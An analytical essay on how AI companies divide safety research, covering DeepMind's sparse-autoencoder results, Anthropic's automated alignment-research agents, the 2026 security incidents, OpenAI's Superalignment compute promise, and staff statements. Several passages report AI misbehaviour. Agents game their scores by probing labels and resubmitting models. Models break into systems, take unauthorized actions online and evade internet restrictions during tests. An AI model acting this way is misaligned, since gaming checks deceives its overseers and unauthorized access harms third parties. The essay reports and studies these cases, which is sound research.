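Researchers have no trustworthy measure of whether a model has hidden goals, or of how close they are to being able to find out. Ren and colleagues left interpretability out of their 2024 study because it had no well-established benchmarks. They found two commonly used benchmarks for research on supervising systems more capable than people, and both mainly measured capability. A research director could therefore end an eighteen-month study of hidden goals without lowering any safety score in the next release, and the scores could even rise if the researchers moved to refusal testing.

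## Cases of changed research priorities inside AI companies

Companies seldom announce that they have ended a long safety study. In three public cases from 2025 and 2026, priorities changed after a disappointing experiment at Google DeepMind, after Anthropic found that AI agents could do some safety research, and after security failures at Anthropic and OpenAI. Cases like these can show that a team dropped a method because it scored badly, for example, but not how often this happens, because companies choose what to publish. A team that lost half its staff to a launch deadline would have little reason to write about it. Most of what we know about the best-known example, the end of OpenAI's Superalignment team, comes from people who left.

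### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can recognize, such as violence or a question mark. Researchers train the autoencoder to use few features while preserving as much of the original activations as possible.

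In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave research on improving sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained in a post that the team had put a lot of work into the method, but it was hard to tell how well it worked because nobody has a list of the true features inside a model. They reasoned that if the method were ever going to help with ambitious tasks, it should already make something new possible.

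The team wanted a task that they could measure objectively, that other people cared about, and that might suit autoencoders. They chose detecting harmful requests, including those disguised with jailbreaks. The standard tool is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the activations, with weights learned from labeled examples. It can pick up accidental patterns in those examples. The team hoped that a probe limited to a few readable features would ignore these patterns and do better on unfamiliar requests.

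The researchers trained probes on the activations of Gemma 2, a small Google model, using 4,046 prompts. They tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources with different jailbreaks. The test included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding sentence in capital letters. A probe's score was the chance that it would rate a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5.

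The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A probe using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training prompts. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted. Further training on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe given only the autoencoder's version of the activations scored about 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts than one given the originals, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost relevant information.

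Autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing that only the harmless training examples contained questions. The linear probe might have relied on this accidental difference. The team corrected it before the final comparison, so the autoencoders helped improve the test of the linear probe that outperformed them.

Smith and colleagues said that this result alone would not have changed their plans. They also cited failures on other tasks, such as removing knowledge from a model, and noted that most of the successes were in niche or contrived settings. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions about probes in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, co-wrote that paper, so it isn't fully independent confirmation. Researchers at Anthropic, however, found a slight advantage for autoencoders in detecting biology-related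 misuse.

### One score corrects another

Researchers already scored autoencoder designs on how accurately they reconstructed the activations and how few features they used. But *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, warns that accurate reconstruction may be a poor proxy for usefulness. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* later tested the proxy on artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although they explained about 71% of the variation in the data.

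A team that reported only its autoencoders' reconstruction scores could have shown steady progress for years without learning whether the method was useful. Comparing autoencoders with a simple alternative on a practical task revealed the problem. Kantamneni and Engels, who had wanted autoencoders to win, describe being "initially tricked by promising results", which disappeared once they looked harder for a strong alternative. This is the strongest public case for the view that measurement improves research.

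The practical task is also a proxy, and Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, thought it was the wrong one. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder, with clear features and nothing missing, might not produce probes that work better on unfamiliar prompts. In that case, the experiment is weak evidence of whether autoencoders find the right features. He thought that the probes' loss to a simple classifier should lower expectations for interpretability as a whole. Nanda replied that several failures combined had changed his mind, and that a method for finding important concepts should at least come close to the classifier on a concept as important as harmful intent.

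The same score could justify different research cuts, depending on how a company interprets it. A director who accepted Nanda's reading would move people from autoencoders to other interpretability research, while one who accepted Marks's reading might move some of them out of interpretability.

Nanda's team planned to study how training changes a model, how deception works in models that researchers have deliberately trained to deceive, and how to interpret models that reason at length before answering. Much of this is still uncertain research rather than routine testing. The team also left open the possibility of returning to autoencoders if someone made progress on the method's main problems.

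### The argument over full understanding

Late in 2025, Nanda, Engels and other members of the team turned this experience into a general policy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. Instead, they would choose problems that suit their skills and matter for making advanced AI go well, and measure progress on proxy tasks. They encouraged other researchers to do the same.

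Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the older aim of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, speaking only for himself. He compared this to using a debugger, a tool that lets a programmer inspect a running program. Without one, a programmer prints out a few values at a time and may keep believing something false about the program. Similarly, someone who only observes a model's behavior may be unable to tell whether it is scheming. Gao also expects future AI to differ greatly from current models, so a method that works for reasons nobody understands could stop working without warning.

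Gao agreed that a research field needs good feedback, and argued that the ambitious approach provides it. For example, researchers who think they have found the circuit that produces a behavior can disable the rest of the model and see whether the behavior remains. The circuit that researchers found for one simple behavior in 2022 included more than two dozen attention heads, or over 1,500 channels. Gao's group can now explain behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, but in small models that they train to be easy to interpret, so the comparison with 2022 is imperfect.

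Gao also described an incentive problem. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so researchers use weaker ones. Suppose a team's circuits explain 90% of a behavior on an old test and 30% on a stricter one. Switching would be good for the research but would make the team's next report look worse. Gao's solution is for the field to value rigor more. That might work for papers, which other specialists read, but an investor or chief executive who sees the score fall may not know that the test got harder.

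A commenter on Gao's post doubted that anyone could fully understand a large model, because it contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Checking even one answer about it would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. The commenter still wanted much of this research to continue, because it might produce new tools and apply better to future models. Another commenter worried that pragmatic methods can ultimately achieve less, because developers who use a signal from inside a model to correct its behavior also give the model an incentive to hide that signal.

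Critics of the pragmatic policy also raised Goodhart's law. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the change but warns that a proxy task is likely to drift from the real goal as researchers optimize for it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* claims that when a field judges work by both understanding and metrics, metrics come to outweigh understanding. The DeepMind case doesn't settle this, because the team used its test to decide whether to continue, not to train a better autoencoder. A test used once to judge a method has less time to drift from the real goal than a target that a team works towards for two years.

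A reader of the DeepMind post objected that people could hardly have predicted the uses of the most important breakthroughs. Newton, for example, would have struggled to say how mechanics would change the world before he invented it. This is a reasonable argument for funding some research without a practical test, but many unsuccessful theories also lacked practical uses at first, and the argument doesn't help a manager distinguish them from future breakthroughs.

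None of the accounts mentions an investor, a regulator or a staff appraisal as a reason for the change. The team chose its own test and published a result that made its earlier investment look less wise. Nanda also had another reason to change course. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, reported that Nanda thought the most ambitious vision of interpretability was "probably dead" because of technical and practical barriers. Expectations about when dangerous AI will arrive may matter as well. One of Gao's supporters thought a research program should count as promising if it could make progress with ten years of effort, perhaps including a lot of AI labor, but someone who expects dangerous AI much sooner might not fund it.

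Commercial usefulness could also have played a part, since the team expected linear probes to monitor for unsafe behavior with little compute, but nothing in the team's account suggests that this was decisive. The team ended one uncertain line of research because of its measurements, and had good reasons to do so. There is no sign that pressure to report progress caused the decision.

### Research by AI agents

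In an experiment published in April 2026, Anthropic chose to use nine AI agents to automate a safety problem that already had a clear score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues explained the choice in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* with an argument that sounds like the multitask model: every hour a person spends on a well-specified problem is an hour away from vaguer and riskier research. If agents did the well-specified work, people would have more time for the rest.

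The problem was how to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, much as people might one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the main task, a model had to choose which of two chat answers people preferred. The score measured how much of the gap between the weak and strong models a training method recovered:

gap recovered = (student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy)

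The best possible accuracy is the strong model's accuracy when researchers train it on correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the best possible student gets 80%. The two human researchers' score of 0.23 would then mean the student gets 64.6% right, and the agents' score of 0.97 would mean it gets 79.4% right.

The humans had only tuned four existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit as many attempts as they liked. The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. For example, an agent could work out the correct label by changing one answer and seeing whether its score went up. On a mathematics task, another ignored the weak teacher and chose whichever answer was most common. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says the company detected and disqualified such entries.

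The agents' best method also worked on new tasks, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. Their next-best method made coding results worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full training system, it improved results by half a percentage point, which could have been chance. They suspected they had applied it badly, but also noted that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

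### Ten alignment failures

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended this approach to ten kinds of bad behavior. For each, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again.

The score combined three to five benchmarks for each kind of failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated what share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. They then took the geometric mean, which lowers the overall score when results are uneven. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. If it makes no progress on one of them, its overall score is zero. The researchers also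 rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general capability.

| Alignment failure | What the benchmarks penalize | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Stating something the model privately knows is false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
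| Social bias | Letting someone's demographic group shape the content | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or acting on personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert steps for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

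For all ten failures, the leading methods also improved behavior on a benchmark that the agents never saw. When agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over. This is evidence that several scores plus a hidden one protect against Goodhart's law better than a single score does. The agents still tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same model in case it scored higher by chance.

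The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that people worked on. Chen and colleagues didn't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no detectable difference.

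Anthropic also tested the method on a more capable model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the safety gap on simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior. The released version, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Anthropic cautioned that such tests are only proxies for real behavior and that it hadn't checked whether the gains would survive extensive further training.

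### Work that still needs people

An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while Chen and colleagues paid people $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than one researcher for an eight-hour day, though this leaves out the cost of the chips used for training.

An hour of agent time is useful only if the agent can tell whether it has made progress. There is no benchmark for a failure nobody has noticed, so agents have nothing to optimize. Other failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. If each attempt took three days instead of half an hour, five agents working in parallel would need 90 days to make 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

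Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes kinds of research by how people judge it. In "number go up" work, they check whether a metric improved, such as whether a model became less sycophantic. In what he calls normal science, they judge whether an experiment was sound, how to interpret it and what to try next. They usually have no single score, but experiments can prove them wrong, and fields such as biology have made steady progress this way. Conceptual research includes working out which threats to worry about or whether an overall safety argument holds. People can't check these conclusions by experiment, so they can only think and argue about them, and they often keep disagreeing.

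Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating normal science and work that can be scored. He worries most about conceptual research, though some of it becomes testable as AI advances. For example, researchers once had mostly theoretical discussions about models that pretend to be aligned, but they can now run experiments on such models.

By his classification, much of the search for hidden goals is normal science. A director who can't quantify progress on an eighteen-month study could still ask three outside researchers whether its last experiment was well designed and what it ruled out. The review might take a few days and would give the director something to report. It would work less well for conceptual research, where the reviewers might disagree.

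Deciding how to divide research effort may be one of the hardest tasks to automate. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that even AI agents with no wish to sabotage research could produce convincing but wrong assessments of safety. They are concerned about tasks that have no clear criteria and that people systematically misjudge. One example is dividing resources between research directions, which requires judging whether each is worth pursuing and whether together they cover enough ground. A company that asked an AI system to make these decisions would have no reliable score for checking them.

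### Who gets the time that agents save?

Wen and colleagues hope that as agents take over measurable safety work, companies will move people to uncertain research. For example, a safety team of ten might have six people on measurable work and four on uncertain research. If agents took over most of the measurable work, three people might be enough to supervise them. The company could move the other three to uncertain research, for a total of seven.

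The company could also ask those three people to write benchmarks for the agents. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to move from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Some of that design work is uncertain research, but some is routine, such as writing the twentieth variation on a refusal test. A manager who sees agents achieve a large improvement on each new benchmark within two days will be tempted to ask for more.

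Neither study shows where the saved time went. Anthropic carried out the April research partly through its Fellows Program, and the lead author of the August study was also a fellow, so the experiments don't show that the company took permanent staff off long-term projects. They also don't show that reporting pressure led Anthropic to pick scored problems. Anthropic said it deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, which is a sensible way to begin. If both its agents and its people work mainly on scored problems a year from now, that would suggest that the saved time hadn't gone to riskier research.

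### After the incidents of summer 2026

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into systems during cybersecurity tests. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, described the company's response.

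ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic was temporarily moving 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) lists the other changes as real-time monitoring, stronger isolation for models during tests, and stricter controls on training. The company could finish most of this work in months and check whether it had been done.

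The incidents, rather than a scheduled review, prompted these changes, but measurement still played a part. In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release tests had given no sign of misbehavior this severe. It then added tests for the same behavior, including a faulty hacking exercise that a model can't solve without attacking something outside it. It also renewed its efforts to fix training environments that reward bad behavior.

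Those responses are reasonable, but the failure of the earlier tests was also a reason for research that might explain why a model misbehaves, because the next failure may not resemble the last one. Anthropic acknowledged that this was "unsettled science" and that finding the most worrying behavior before release remained difficult. It announced how many engineers would work on security, but the accounts of its response don't include a comparable figure for long-term safety research.

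Outside pressure may explain part of the reaction. US Rep. Casar's office noted in a letter that the earliest incident went undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic began reviewing its test records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and security engineers would reassure investors and business customers. These facts are also compatible with the company simply wanting to stop its models from breaking into other people's computers.

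OpenAI responded partly by pausing work. Axios reported in August that the company had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra*. In September, after an agent got around internet restrictions during training, the company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools, the Press Trust of India reported.

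These pauses slowed capability research but did not necessarily help safety research. Two weeks might be enough to repair a monitoring system, but not to learn much about hidden goals. Taken literally, the September pause would also have stopped safety researchers from running tool-use experiments with those models. A team studying how the newest model behaves as an agent could have lost more time than a team working on a small, older model.

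The public record doesn't show whether long-term safety research at either company gained or lost staff. The 150 people Anthropic moved were product engineers, so they probably didn't come from safety teams, and they may even have relieved safety researchers of security work. But people new to a problem need help from those who understand it. If every ten engineers needed half of one safety researcher's time, advising them would take the equivalent of seven or eight full-time researchers, even though no safety team would have lost members.

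Anthropic could show whether the emergency changed its research priorities by publishing how many hours its long-term safety teams spent on their own projects in June and in October. It would be just as informative to know what the researchers who had been helping the engineers do once the engineers return to their old jobs. If those researchers stay to run the new tests before each release, the company's priorities have changed, whereas a return to their earlier studies would mean the emergency only delayed that work by a few months.

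## What staff say in letters, resignations, interviews and surveys

Some researchers have said publicly how their companies treated long safety projects, and others have done so anonymously.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. It hoped to solve the core technical problems within four years but said it might fail.

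The team lasted less than a year. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said the team never got close to the promised amount. Its chips came out of the company's ordinary computing budget, which executives reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between budget meetings, but executives routinely turned the team down. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

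OpenAI was therefore running a four-year project on a three-month budget, a short commitment of the kind that discourages exploration in Manso's model. But none of Kahn's sources said executives refused the requests because the team had too few results. Product launches and capability research needed the same chips, so the refusals are stronger evidence that safety research lost out to other work than that uncertain safety research lost out to safety work with measurable results.

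The team's output fits the second claim a little better. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. Anthropic later gave the same problem to its nine AI agents because it had a clear score. According to one source, the shortage of chips held back the team's more ambitious ideas. But a shortage of chips favors experiments that need little compute, whether or not they have a clear score, so this is only weak evidence.

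Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage had worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. The team had then lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its chips. Another source said the problem had existed from the start. This disagreement makes it less likely that the sources coordinated their story, but they may all have sympathized with the team. It would also help to know how often executives refused other teams' requests, since most research teams at AI companies want more chips.

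Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike that safety work needed "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing" and close attention at every step. Kahn took this to mean much more testing of models in development and less theoretical work on how to make future models safe. If he is right, OpenAI's leaders openly chose to move towards measurable work. They presented this as a better way to do research, which it may be, and didn't mention pressure to report progress.

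Some of the team's research also continued after OpenAI disbanded the team. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, said some of those who stayed could work on similar projects in other teams. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, considered a more favorable view of moving the team's members into the company's wider research arm. People who sit near those training the next model may find it easier to get their methods used.

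Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reports Kokotajlo's estimate that OpenAI had employed about 30 people on the long-term risks of very capable AI and that about 16 remained by August 2024. Of those who had left by then, Leike, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Todor Markov were working at Anthropic by July 2026. Safety research as a whole therefore lost fewer people than OpenAI did.

### What the promise left open

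One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. The figure could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. The table compares these readings, assuming OpenAI had secured enough chips by July 2023 to supply 100 units of computing a year.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
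|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Most of it in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

If the team used two units in its first year, OpenAI would be far behind schedule on the first reading and ahead of schedule on the last. On the last reading, the earliest anyone could show that the company had broken its promise would be the summer of 2027, three years after it disbanded the team.

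OpenAI promised safety research 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, though people often describe the promise as 20% of all the company's computing power. If that total quadrupled every year, OpenAI could keep its promise in full while safety's share fell from 20% to 5% after one year and about 0.3% after three.

OpenAI also didn't make clear who would get the chips. Directly after introducing the new team, it dedicated them to "this effort", but elsewhere it dedicated them to the problem of aligning superintelligence and said it expected many teams to contribute. It also described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT.

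In a 2024 letter published by Senator Schatz's office, five US senators asked OpenAI how it would meet the promise and, if it wouldn't, what percentage of its computing went to safety. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered that the company would still allocate 20% of its computing to safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). In a post quoted by NDTV (2024), Altman wrote that the commitment covered "safety efforts across the entire company".

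OpenAI was right that the original promise extended beyond one team. But the 2024 wording could also cover filters and tests for ChatGPT, which the company had treated as separate a year earlier. OpenAI could then meet the whole commitment with measurable work and give nothing to the research the promise was originally about.

According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team had received only around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on its oldest hardware. This is consistent with what Kahn's sources said, although the two publications may have spoken to some of the same people. The percentage also depends on which total is used. If OpenAI's computing power had tripled since July 2023, 2% of the new total would be 6% of the old one, and the company could claim to be ahead of the second row of the table.

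OpenAI could have made the promise checkable by saying, for example, that the Superalignment team would have 5,000 chips of a named type from October 2023 to July 2027, and that an outside auditor would publish the team's actual use every January. Naming the type of chip would have stopped the company from handing over its oldest hardware, and naming the team would have stopped it from later counting other work toward the promise. A team of 25 might not have been able to use that many chips in its first year, so the promise would also have needed a rule for carrying over unused time.

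### OpenAI's later safety teams

OpenAI has kept reorganizing its safety work. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving as the company merged safety and research under a new vice president. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) also describes one executive taking charge of both. That executive can move chips to safety research without having to persuade another department. But if OpenAI judges that executive mainly on the next model, long safety projects may have nobody senior to defend them.

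The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the report was right, it complicates the idea that pressure to report progress protects measurable work, because the team did the kind of testing a company needs before a release. However, OpenAI might have moved the same people and tests elsewhere.

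In October 2026, OpenAI defended firing the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of a July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He said OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he communicated with METR, but he believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)).

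OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three violated its policies on sensitive information, and denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns. We can't tell from outside who is right. Either way, the firings could make other employees more cautious with outside reviewers, who depend on staff to tell them what a risk report leaves out.

In a statement included in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI also addressed Korbak's warning, saying it invests "significant resources" in making sure its models can still be monitored and pointing to its publications and tests on monitoring. It did not say how many people or chips it assigns to this work. A company's publication count can stay high for a while after it shrinks a team, because papers often appear months after the work is done.

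### Pacing the Frontier

The July 2026 statement "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI. A copy of the public list of signatories made on July 28 contains 1,134 people. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62 (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*).

Senior leaders also signed the proposal, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as well. The signatories asked the government to act but didn't ask their employers for more safety researchers or chips. The journalist Garrison Lovely complained that much of the proposal's appeal came from being unobjectionable. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that each company could already slow the others down by slowing down itself.

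The comments that 70 signatories left are more useful here than the statement. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams "have to sprint to prevent new risks to society every few months" and would eventually meet problems that need more time. He attributes these short deadlines to the pace of AI progress and doesn't mention investors or regulators.

Other signatories described how competition affects safety work. Jon Wolverton, a software engineer at Google, thought competition led companies to minimize their work on catastrophic risks. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that safety gets momentary attention before everyone returns to the race, and wanted the industry to redirect more of its capabilities to safety research. Mathieu Lariviere, a project manager at Meta, came closest to saying that companies favor measurable work. He wrote that the controls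 companies were introducing were "the easy ones" and that current incentives were worst at producing what was most needed.

Xerxes Dotiwalla, who works on AI safety at Google, wrote that people can test whether an AI system behaves well, but not yet "whether it will keep behaving well when it matters".

These comments show that several people at different companies see the same problem. They don't measure how common the view is, because only people who supported the statement could comment, and most of them didn't. Wolverton and Lariviere may also not know how their companies' safety teams choose projects.

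### A resignation at Anthropic

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake.

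Coxon told Axios that he gave up his Anthropic equity by leaving after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). He still held shares in OpenAI, but he had criticized both companies, so it's hard to see what he stood to gain by speaking out.

He is sincere, but he is not a good source on how Anthropic divides its research, because he worked on training models rather than on safety and was there only briefly. He also told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners or skip steps in overseeing its models.

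Two people who lead safety research at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of his message. Evan Hubinger wrote that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team and was speaking for himself, wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align AI, only methods that can "nudge AIs towards better behavior", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

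Hubinger's and Marks's statements are more informative than the resignation because both researchers know the work and are still at Anthropic. The statements suggest that the most important part of the company's safety research is the uncertain part, and that it is far from finished. This may be because too few people work on it or because it is very hard. Neither researcher said that the company had moved people off it.

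### What the companies did in response

After the 2024 departures, OpenAI created a safety and security committee, restated its 20% commitment, and appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board. It also said it was changing exit agreements that had let it take back former employees' shares if they criticized the company. It did not publish how much computing power its long-term safety research received.

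In 2026 the companies again responded mostly in ways outsiders could see. Nolan attributes the training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic partly to growing concern among researchers, though the hacking incidents alone might have been reason enough. The Los Angeles Times presents Amodei's September essay on pacing as his response to Coxon. Amodei later told CNBC that Anthropic could drive at 90 miles an hour instead of 200 and spend the rest of its surplus "building the model in the right way". He didn't say how much of that surplus would go to research.

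Anthropic published its estimate of safety's share of research computing about ten days after Coxon resigned. Staff might want such a number, but the data came from July, so the company may already have been planning to publish it when he resigned.

Staff pressure seems to have produced more public commitments than research. The evidence is lopsided, because a company announces a new committee right away but might add ten people to a study of hidden goals without telling anyone. Still, both companies had good reason to announce any increase in long-term research, since it would have answered their critics directly.

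Staff can also ask for the wrong thing. If researchers judge their employer by whether it publishes a safety framework or brings in an outside evaluator, they press it for visible results, as a regulator does. Researchers know better than regulators what to ask for. For instance, they could demand that the company tell them whenever it closes or shrinks a long project.

### Launches, metrics and reorganizations

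Interview studies include people who never resign or sign letters. Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26people who worked on responsible AI at 19 organizations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021). Responsible AI includes fairness, transparency and preventing harm from products. Many of those interviewed said the work was done in response to outside pressure, such as bad publicity, and that their organizations' measures of success didn't capture its value.

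In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) studied technology workers responsible for bringing ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organized around product launches. Their managers rewarded progress on metrics, but they found ethics hard to quantify. Frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships they relied on. Raising problems was personally risky, especially for workers from marginalized groups.

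The economic models leave out the effect of reorganizations. Suppose a researcher spends a year persuading the people who train models to save extra data for her study of hidden goals. If a reorganization moves those people to other teams, she may have to start again, even if nobody has cut her budget. A reorganization is much less likely to disrupt a test that runs automatically on every new model.

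Both studies suggest that launches and metrics shape safety work, and neither depends on a single dramatic case. But most interviewees worked on products and had to persuade other teams to change them. An interpretability researcher at Anthropic may have more independence and more sympathetic managers. The interviewees also agreed to talk about obstacles, so people content with their jobs may be underrepresented.

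### How companies judge safety researchers

The leading AI companies don't appear to publish how often they appraise safety researchers or what earns a promotion. This is a serious gap, because appraisals are the most direct way a short review cycle can affect which projects a researcher chooses.

A researcher appraised every six months would have two appraisals before finishing an eighteen-month study. By then, a colleague who writes tests might have contributed to three model releases. A good manager could still rate the researcher highly for well-designed experiments, including ones that failed. But a committee comparing people from different teams may not know the research well enough to do that, and would find the colleague's record easier to judge.

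Limits on publishing could make this worse. After leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" there on people who tried to publish research on the risks of very capable AI, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI told Goldman that it valued rigorous debate about AI risks. A paper may be the only evidence of progress that researchers studying these risks can show a promotion committee or another employer. If they can't publish, work on a less sensitive topic becomes more attractive.

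### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys reach many more people than interviews, but most of them work outside the leading companies' safety teams. Nolan writes that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The figure was 10% when the question was specifically about people losing control of advanced AI.

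In a larger survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), about 70% of respondents thought AI safety research should have a higher priority than it did. The respondents were among 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Most of those invited didn't reply, and people worried about AI may have been more likely to reply. Goldman names Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun among the prominent researchers who think the field exaggerates the danger.

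A research director couldn't use this survey to decide how to divide a safety team, even if the sample were representative. Someone who wants safety prioritized more might want better refusal tests, more work on hidden goals, or both. The question was also about society's priorities rather than an employer's, so a researcher could answer "more" while believing her own company already does enough.

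### Who speaks, and who stays quiet

People who leave a company may have been unusually unhappy or worried. When 14 of 30 people leave a group, the remaining 16 might have stayed because they disagreed with those who left, thought they could do more good inside, or needed the salary.

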